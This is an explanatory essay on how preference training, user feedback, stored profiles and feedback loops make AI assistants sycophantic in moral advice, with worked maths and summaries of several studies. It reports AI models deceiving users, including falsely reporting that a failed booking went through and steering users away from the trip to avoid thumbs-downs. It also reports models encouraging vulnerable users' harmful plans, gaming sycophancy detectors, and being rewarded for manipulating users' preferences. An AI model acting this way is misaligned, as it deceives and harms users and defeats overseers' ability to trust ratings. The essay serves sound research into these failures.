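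Weights correct only for differences that someone has recorded. OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender and has to guess it from their names. Weighting by age also doesn't help if approvers of every age are three times as likely to respond as disapprovers. In the earlier example, each age group would show 75% approval when the truth was 50%, so any weighted average of the groups would also show 75%.

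Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy for unrecorded differences. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that people may disagree about it. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in predicting which answers people found helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A similar method might flag the answer about pretending to be ill, provided that some people with invisible illnesses had rated it.

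To weight the ratings, a company also has to decide whether they should represent its users, all living adults, or everyone the answers affect. It can't settle this by collecting more ratings, because the choice is partly a moral judgement about whose opinions and interests ought to count.

People who gave no ratings have none to reweight. A representative panel might include people in the friend's position, but the data include the woman's friend only as the woman described her, and reweighting cannot recover the friend's own account.

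## How training on a biased signal changes a model

Suppose 62% of people who confess to something prefer a reply that excuses them to one that challenges them. Training on their choices doesn't copy this proportion, so the resulting assistant may excuse people far less or far more than 62% of the time, depending on how strongly the training optimizes for those choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which way a given signal will move a model, and how far.

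### From a small preference to a large shift

Their result concerns one prompt at a time, so take the woman's account of her day at the beach. It needs four symbols:

- $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before training.
- $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer.
- $g(y)$ is 1 if the answer excuses her and 0 if it challenges her.
- $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers.

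Developers want high scores from a model that stays fairly close to where it started. Shapira and colleagues express this as a search for the new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $E_{\pi}[r]$ is the average score of the new model's answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large $\beta$ makes moving cheap. The problem has an exact solution:

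$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_0\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r(y)}$, which grows with the answer's score, $r(y)$. It then divides by $Z$, the average weight over the original model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The share of excusing answers after training is therefore $E_0[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the share before training, $E_0[g]$, gives

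$$E_\beta[g] - E_0[g] = \frac{E_0[g\,e^{\beta r}] - E_0[g]\,E_0[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The numerator of the middle expression is a covariance, and $Z$ is always positive. So excuses become more common if, among the answers the model already gives, the excusing ones have larger weights on average than the rest. Whether the woman deserved an excuse matters only if it affects the scores.

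Suppose that 30% of the model's initial answers excuse her, and that each scores 0.5 higher than any answer that challenges her. In the usual model of preferences, this gap means that 62% of raters prefer the excuse. At a pressure of 1, an answer that excuses her gets $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times the weight of one that challenges her. The share of answers that excuse her becomes $0.30 \times 1.65 / (0.30 \times 1.65 + 0.70)$, or about 41%. At a pressure of 4, the ratio of weights is $e^{2}$, or 7.4, and the share is 76%. The table also shows a model that initially excuses her 5% of the time.

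| Pressure | Ratio of weights | Share of excuses, starting at 30% | Share of excuses, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% | 13% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% | 28% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 96% | 74% |

At a pressure of 8, the first model almost always excuses her, although 38% of raters would rather see her challenged. Training has turned the preference of a modest majority into a nearly uniform response. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the pressure values depend on how the scores are scaled, and nobody can use this table to look up the pressure on a real product.

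Pressure can build up when a company repeatedly retrains a deployed model and penalises distance only from the latest version. If the scores stay the same, the weights from each round multiply, so four rounds at a pressure of 1 have the same effect as one round at a pressure of 4. A company that releases a new version every few hours could therefore end up with a model far from the original, even if each update is small.

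A developer can also optimize for the score without retraining the model, by having it write several answers and sending the user the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this method. In the example, if the model writes four answers, the user sees a challenge only when all four are challenges, which happens with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%. The user sees an excuse the other 76% of the time.

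More pressure can sometimes reduce excuses, because strong training depends heavily on the best-scoring answers of each kind. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose every excuse scores 1, while nine in ten challenging answers are cold and score 0, and the tenth is so tactful that it scores 2. Excuses have the higher average score, and at a pressure of 1 their share rises from 30% to 42%. But at a pressure of 3, the tactful answers outweigh the excuses, and the share of excuses falls to 17%. So if users love a kind and honest answer, and the model sometimes writes one, hard training on their ratings could make it more honest. It could also make the model less honest if a few excuses are unusually charming.

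These results describe an ideal case with unlimited preference data and training that finds the exact optimum. Real training only approximates this case, and a model may also learn to score well in ways nobody intended.

### Which preferences tilt the scores

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to what they call mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If a rater prefers the agreeing answer with probability $P$, the log-odds are $\ln(P/(1-P))$, which is zero when raters are evenly split. The mixed-pair bias is the average of these log-odds over the mixed pairs the starting model would produce. If raters' choices fit the usual preference formula, this bias equals the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers, so its sign gives the direction in which gentle training will move the model. If the choices fit only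 roughly, a positive bias that is large compared with the misfit still guarantees a positive gap.

A 62% preference gives a bias of about 0.5, as in the example. This is realistic for at least one source of feedback, since votes on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer in at least 62% of untied comparisons about invalid moral claims.

Counting how often agreement wins is not enough to find the bias. Suppose nine in ten excuses beat a challenging answer 60% of the time, but the tenth is so grovelling that it loses 99.5% of the time. Excuses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.16. Gentle training would therefore make excuses rarer, because the strong dislike of the grovelling ones outweighs the mild preference for the rest.

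Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They used factual questions in which the user was wrong, such as one suggesting that muscle turns into fat if you don't exercise, or wrongly doubted the model. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

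The scores favoured correction on the other 60% to 70% of prompts, so these reward models had learned a good deal about truth. The 30% to 40% figure may also be somewhat too high. The agreeing answers came from instructions to support the user, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded their encouraging style rather than the agreement itself.

All of these questions had known answers. The theorems place no restriction on the behaviour $g$, so they apply to excusing a lie as well as to endorsing a false claim about muscle, but the 30% to 40% figure can't be applied to moral questions. Moral questions might show more tilt, because raters can look up whether muscle turns into fat and reward the correct answer, but can't look up whether a tired person may cancel on a friend. This is only an inference, and the tilt surely depends on who does the rating.

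Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, but also because they prefer answers that match their own opinions. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a mistaken user then rates the correction of their own mistake. Shapira and colleagues predict that using raters who didn't write the prompts would produce less sycophantic reward models.

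In deployment, the person who rates an answer is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt. If the conjecture is right, results from paid annotators will tend to understate the bias in a product's thumbs-ups. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. The contrast between Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's paid annotators gives it some support, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether it is right.

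### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this kind of feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. These users gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the model on them. They repeated this cycle several times.

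In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

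Few real users would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues next made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded such advice. The others rewarded good advice. Each prompt described the user's character, calling vulnerable users gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving well with everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

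The ratings of the 98% did not protect the 2% because the two groups' ratings belonged to different prompts, as do those of people on opposite sides of a quarrel. The covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, so if the model can distinguish two kinds of user, each kind's ratings affect only how it treats that kind. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. Users, however, reveal a great deal about themselves in the conversation they then rate.

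The experiment shows what training does with exploitable ratings, but it gives little evidence about how many real users give them. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the vulnerable users reward harm, and they say that another setting, in which a harmful act always turns out to be pleasant, is unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if only a small minority of real people react this way in some situations. That reaction seems plausible for someone who wants permission to drink.

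Two years later, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, ran an experiment much closer to the beach day. They used a published method for training empathetic chatbots that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In the method's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied that share from zero to 50%, trained a small Qwen model on each mix, and tested each trained model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The Reddit community had blamed the poster in half of them.

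Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without any validation-seekers left that figure at 34% to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix raised it by 3 to 4 points, so the reactions of a minority were enough to change the model.

This model became more willing to excuse everyone, whereas the model in the earlier experiment singled out particular users. The share of posters it excused rose by 11 points among those who had asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, and by 13 points among those who had made no such request. The models differed because Zhang and colleagues had hidden each user's goal, and the opening message was a poor guide to it, so the model could satisfy users who wanted validation only by being more lenient with people in general. When they stated the goal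 during training, the model behaved much as Williams and colleagues had found. It excused at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with the others.

The model could still distinguish right from wrong by Reddit's standards. It excused blameless posters more often than guilty ones, and the gap did not shrink on a standard statistical measure. But training had changed how strong the case against a poster had to be before the model judged them at fault. A developer who tested whether the model could still recognise bad behaviour might miss this change in its values.

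Zhang and colleagues also tested chatbots that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones excused more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their starting models did. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because the starting models differ from the finished ones in several ways, and the researchers' advance prediction about two of the six came true for only one. But the controlled experiments used language models to simulate users, and in one run with a Llama model, excuses rose by 6 points even though none of the simulated users sought validation, so the mix of users was not the only cause.

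### Can developers correct the reward?

If the trouble is a gap in scores, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. It replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda A$, where $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with a user who is mistaken and 0 otherwise, and

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

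Here $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is that of the correcting ones. In the example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure. With this penalty, the two kinds of answer have equal scores and the share of excuses stays at 30%. Of all models no more sycophantic than the original, this one is closest to what training would have produced without the penalty, so it keeps as much as possible of what else people's preferences taught it.

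The penalty keeps the share at 30% but does not lower it. It also applies only when the user is mistaken, so using it on moral questions and filtering moral feedback both require a moral standard from outside the ratings. Applying the penalty to every user would teach the model to withhold agreement from people who had done nothing wrong.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier study in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties for excusing people, and the results varied between training runs. One penalty removed the excuses completely in one run, partly in a second and not at all in a third.

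Any penalty for sycophancy needs a detector for agreement, and a model trained against that detector will learn to exploit its mistakes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up separate scores for named traits, so a developer can see and change what each trait contributes. Penalising sycophancy this way made answers less sensitive to users' stated opinions, but some sensitivity remained, partly because even a large penalty has no effect on flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

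Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned a subtler way to avoid a thumbs-down. It began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they were sure about going to New York in such weather.

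A more radical remedy is to replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this approach, because such a judge need not inherit people's biases. But the judge can acquire the same bias in other ways. An AI system following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, produced the preference data for the trait-by-trait reward model, and the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated users' emotional reactions with a judge's rating of the whole conversation. The judge did not know what the user wanted but could see how the user reacted, and about three-quarters of the effect remained.

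Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a well-meant principle can go wrong. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics defined the value as agreement. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model with a judge that used these rubrics, and other copies with rubrics for the opposite of each value.

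After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the appealing values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages, and those trained for the opposites with 36.93%. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it went in the same direction in all 20 pairs. It grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, as one would expect from a theory of optimisation pressure. It should not be taken as typical of AI judges, because the researchers chose the 20 values as likely to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some of the gaps went the other way.

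Developers can also balance users' ratings with a separate reward. If that reward scores excuses 0.5 lower on average, gentle training will leave the share of excuses roughly unchanged. This fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, in which new signals weakened an older reward that had limited flattery. A biased signal therefore need not produce a biased model, provided that something else offsets the bias and the developer knows how large the offset must be.

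### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models were already sycophantic before preference training. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy without checking this. Yang and colleagues used three small model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish the versions from each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, supervised fine-tuning then has it imitate sample conversations, and preference training comes after that. They ran three sycophancy tests on each family, giving nine comparisons.

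Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average across all nine barely changed. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models had already reached at least 92% of the score they would have after it, and on average they were about as sycophantic as the finished models. One of the largest late increases, 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than people's preferences.

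Part of one test used the Reddit posts whose authors the community had condemned. The table shows how often each model's reply was emotionally validating. Human replies were validating 6.7% of the time.

| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 6.8% | 61.4% | 51.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 5.1% | 74.0% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 | 10.3% | 55.6% | 51.1% |

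Fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise in all three models. The rates in the first column are probably too low because many replies at that stage were incoherent, but even among coherent replies, the rates were only 14% for SmolLM3 and 20% for OLMo 3. Preference training then raised OLMo 3's rate by 14 points and lowered the other two models' rates.

Huang and Cai (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, which studied 30 lines of open models. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They then presented a verdict as the model's own and had the user disagree with it. Most of the models were already giving way before fine-tuning and preference training, and those later stages sometimes raised the average tendency to give way and sometimes lowered it.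 In OLMo 3, the tendency rose when developers added instruction-style text partway through the earlier training. Before the rise, the user's disagreement increased the model's chance of dropping its verdict by 24 percentage points. After 2,000 more steps, the increase was 59 points.

Together these studies make it hard to argue that sycophancy comes mainly from preference data, but they have limits. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves gone through preference training, and Yang and colleagues say they can't rule out that biased feedback entered that way. Their test on the Reddit posts also measures warmth more than excuses. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same measure to their own models, it usually counted a reply as validating even if the reply named the poster's fault. It showed no increase in models that had become 6 to 25 points more likely to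 excuse people at fault. A model's score on this test can therefore stay flat even if what the model excuses has changed.

The covariance formula separates a trait's origin from the direction in which users' ratings now push it. The starting share of excuses comes from earlier training, and the gap in scores comes from the feedback. Yang and colleagues mostly explain the starting share. Biased ratings raise the share of excuses more in a model that already excuses the woman 30% of the time than in one that does so 5% of the time, so early sycophancy can make later feedback more dangerous. When a model is already close to the maximum, ratings can raise the share only slightly. SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training.

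In theory, preference training raises sycophancy when the scores favour it and lowers it when they don't, so the mixed results don't contradict the theory. Shapira and colleagues found that the scores favoured correction on most of their prompts. But Yang and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, using a pattern in each model's internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy. By this measure, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average in all three model families. A slight bias towards flattery in the data therefore need not show up in the finished model, and sceptics should be more cautious about predicting a product's behaviour from its ratings alone.

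Huang and Cai also found that the later stages of training had no consistent effect on how much a model yielded, but largely determined which moral questions it yielded on. Models that shared a base but had different later training yielded on different questions. A model could therefore come to yield less on questions about peanuts and more on questions about broken promises while its average stayed the same.

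None of these experiments trained a model on real users' reactions to advice about their own conduct. Meta's experiment with hearts used real reactions but did not examine moral advice. A direct test would compare two copies of an assistant trained identically, except that only one learned from the ratings of people describing their own quarrels. People with no stake in those quarrels would judge both copies' advice. Training a third copy on strangers' ratings of the same replies would test the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because repeated trials on real people would be expensive and might be unethical. A company that already trains on its users' ratings has accepted most of that cost and risk, and would mainly need to keep a copy not trained on those ratings for comparison.

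## Adapting to one user, and changing that user's judgement

An assistant can become more lenient with the woman who went to the beach without being retrained, because a saved note about her or an earlier chat can change its verdict. If that verdict changes what she believes, her next rating will partly reflect the assistant's influence on her.

### What a stored profile does to a verdict

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of such context on their 14 models. They wrote each test message for a particular invented person and varied the text before it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

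The other conditions rule out some simple explanations. A profile of a different person changed little, so the mere presence of a profile doesn't raise agreement. A very long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so length was not the cause either. A long conversation with one of the invented people raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when someone else had supposedly written the test message. Models apparently become a little more agreeable after any personal conversation, and much more agreeable when they have a description of the person they are answering.

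When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile lost much of its effect, and the total increase fell to 2.42 points. This may not protect users much, since an assistant that reloads its memory at the start of each chat reads the profile shortly before the first question. The figures cover factual and other claims as well as moral ones, so the effect on moral verdicts alone could be larger or smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test with synthetic people, not an estimate of how often real products fail.

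In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks. The students asked it an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, with and without information from these chats. They had adapted each request from a Reddit post whose author the community had condemned, and they counted the answers that did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

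With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The students had not written the requests, which any student could have sent, so their profiles would rarely have contained facts relevant to who was in the wrong.

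The full chats held all the information in the profiles and more, yet they raised the same three models' rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the profiles had a larger effect because they came with an instruction to personalise the answer. If the instruction caused most of the increase, a developer might be able to keep the memory and reword the instruction. That would not help with every model, since Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full chats but showed no significant change with the profiles.

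The models also adapted their explanations of policy to the user's politics. When GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4 could correctly infer a student's political views from the chats, the student rated the model's explanations as closer to those views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. When the model could not infer the student's views, the chats made no such difference.

Agents that keep their own notes could change in a similar way, although neither study tested one. Suppose an agent that handles the woman's email drafts a polite lie to get her out of a dinner, and she sends it. The agent might then save a note that she prefers a polite excuse to an awkward truth. The next time she wants to cancel something, it may draft a lie without asking, because it now treats its own guess about her as an instruction. If it saves the note to a memory her whole team shares, it may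 start drafting lies for her colleagues too.

### Judging a stranger and judging the user

Context can justify a different verdict, so a fair test of accommodation has to hold the facts fixed. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed seven models the same 200 Reddit posts in two ways. They first asked each model to evaluate the narrator's actions, as if the narrator were a third party. They then sent the post on its own, as if the user had written it.

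The models dropped many of their criticisms when they were answering the person they had criticised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical verdicts and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3%, with the other models in between. The opposite change was rare. Llama criticised the user in only 4.0% of the cases where it had excused the narrator, and Claude never did.

Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the researchers asked the models to evaluate the narrator but made no such request with the user's own post. They also sorted replies into only two groups, so a reply that comforted the user without passing judgement counted as excusing them.

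A further comparison avoids this problem because it changed only what the model knew about the user's mood. When the model's instructions said that the user had been feeling lonely, the rate of withheld criticism rose by another 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Since even joy had an effect, the models were probably responding partly to any mention of feelings, not only to signs of vulnerability. Loneliness is a good reason to deliver criticism gently, but a lonely person who has quarrelled with a friend may especially need to hear how to repair the friendship.

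### Telling the quarrel from both sides

The clearest sign that models adapt their judgement to the user comes from telling a model about the same quarrel twice, once from each side. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged not to be in the wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the viewpoint of the person at fault, then asked 11 models to judge both versions. The models could answer only that the teller was or was not in the wrong. On average, they cleared both tellers in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

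This test doesn't depend on whether Reddit's moral standards are right. A model could pass even if its verdict differed from the community's on every quarrel. Its standards might, for instance, allow a tired person to cancel at the last minute and invent an illness. But it would then have to tell the friend with the movers that she had no grounds for complaint, because a model that clears both women is applying neither that standard nor the community's.

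A double acquittal is not strictly a contradiction, though, because two people can fall out without either behaving badly, and the models could not give that answer. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, also found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If the woman's version left out the fake illness, a model that cleared her would be judging a different act. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial.

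It is also unclear how much of the effect is flattery of the user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the user. GPT-4o's rate of double acquittals fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed. Many double acquittals may therefore come from the model accepting whichever version of the story it is given. The practical result is much the same, because people normally give an assistant their own version, and each side is told that they did nothing wrong.

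The product around a model can affect moral verdicts as much as the model does. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) ran the two-sided test on newer models through both the companies' consumer apps and their developer services. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in the app, while DeepSeek did so less often in the app (43.0%) than through the developer service (82.3%). Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the differences, but consumer apps often add instructions and other features that users don't see. A company that adjusts what it regards as tone might therefore change its assistant's moral verdicts by tens of percentage points.

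An assistant can legitimately give different answers to two friends who have quarrelled because one cancelled her offer to help the other. It might tell the woman who cancelled to apologise and tell her friend to hear the apology out, since they have different decisions to make. It might learn from only one of them that the offer was tentative. It can also rely on the account it has heard, as long as it says that its verdict depends on that account. In all these cases, both women could read both replies without finding a conflict. The replies would conflict if the assistant told the woman who cancelled that a good friend would understand, and told her friend that a good friend would never have cancelled.

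Giving way to a user who objects without giving reasons is harder to defend, because the objection adds no facts. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, showed 13 models pictures of people's conduct, asked whether the conduct was wrong, and then disputed each answer. On two sets of pictures, open models reversed their verdicts 34% and 43% of the time on average, and proprietary models 7% and 16%. Most of the open models changed from approval to condemnation more often than the reverse. So accommodating a user who is too hard on other people, or on herself, could make a model harsher rather than more lenient.

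### When ratings reflect the assistant's influence

An assistant that adapts to a user may also change that user's judgement. In the live chats about real quarrels, people felt more in the right after supportive replies than after critical ones. Suppose the assistant keeps telling the woman that friends shouldn't rely on each other for heavy work, and after some weeks she agrees. Her thumbs-up for the next excuse then shows that the assistant persuaded her, but it isn't an independent check on that opinion.

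An assistant's influence on users weakens the evidence their approval provides. Suppose that uninfluenced users approve of 60% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Now suppose the assistant has influenced some users so thoroughly that they approve of any verdict it gives.

| Share of users influenced | Approval if the verdict is right | Approval if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
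|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| 1% | 60.4% | 40.6% | 1.49 |
| 21% | 68.4% | 52.6% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| 90% | 96% | 94% | 1.02 |

As the assistant influences more users' judgement, its ratings improve and each approval gives the developer less information. A thumbs-down stays as informative as before, because only uninfluenced users give one, but the developer receives fewer of them.

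Some influence improves a person's judgement. If the assistant mentions what the movers cost and the woman changes her mind, her new opinion is probably better than her old one. To judge the influence, we need to know whether the assistant could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily.

An AI system can sometimes change a user's factual beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against. A company that chose between the two versions by their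 ratings would have chosen the one that misled people.

Costello and colleagues also had encouraging findings: arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, later corrections undid the harm, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Requiring accuracy would help the woman less, because an assistant can excuse her by saying only true things, such as that everyone needs rest.

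### Which version of the user should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. They use $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate a system's actions, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. In a simplified version of their notation, $R_\theta(a)$ is the score that a person in condition $\theta$ gives to action $a$. Most training methods assume that the scoring never changes. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ change over time, partly because of what the system does. A system's total score over $H$ steps then depends on which version of the person does the scoring:

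$$\text{Initial: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad \text{Real-time: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad \text{Final: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. The original Bob scores the first one at −100 and doing nothing at zero, while the converted Bob scores each later one at +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps, its real-time total is $-100 + 100(H-1)$, or $100(H-2)$. With three or more steps, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone.

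The other two methods also have faults. Final scoring favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard training on human preferences, in which people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Initial scoring protects Bob's original preferences. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the developer recorded those preferences, the system would keep him that way, and would try to draw him back if he began to change his mind. Asking for his preferences again later might not help, since he could sincerely say he wanted to stay as he was.

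The woman would be easier to influence than Bob. She liked the first excuse, so a system that maximised her ratings would have no early loss to make up.

The training horizon, meaning how far into the future training counts scores, also matters. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a change in a person is permanent, a system maximising real-time scores will cause the change if the changed person would give higher scores on average and the horizon is long enough. Training on ratings of single replies gives a model no incentive to spend weeks changing someone. Choosing between models by how often people return takes longer-term effects into account, so it could favour a model that changes its users, even if nobody intended that. Shortening the horizon does not fully solve the problem, because some harmful influence raises scores immediately. Clickbait, for example,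 attracts clicks at first but later loses the reader's trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to whose evaluation should count, and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. One of the most careful allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In Bob's case, that rule permits the system only to do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. But no number of ratings can determine which version of Bob to listen to, and a developer who sides with the original Bob is making a moral judgement.

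### How strong is the loop?

The mathematics shows that a system can benefit from influencing its user, but not how much influence assistants have. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI system and back. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

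A new group then did the task, seeing the classifier's answer after giving their own. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Their first answers gradually moved towards the classifier's, and by the last block of trials they chose "sad" 61% of the time. When people learned from other people in the same way, the bias did not grow.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels after switching 3% of them to "sad", it reproduced the 3% bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it classified every set as sad. Moral ratings may be more like the random labels, since a rating depends on many things besides the moral question.

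However, this was a quick perceptual task with a known answer, and the participants had no stake in whether a face was sad. Glickman and Sharot also did not train another classifier on the second group's altered judgements, so the chain stopped there. They report that an accurate AI system improves people's judgement, so the same process could also spread good moral advice.

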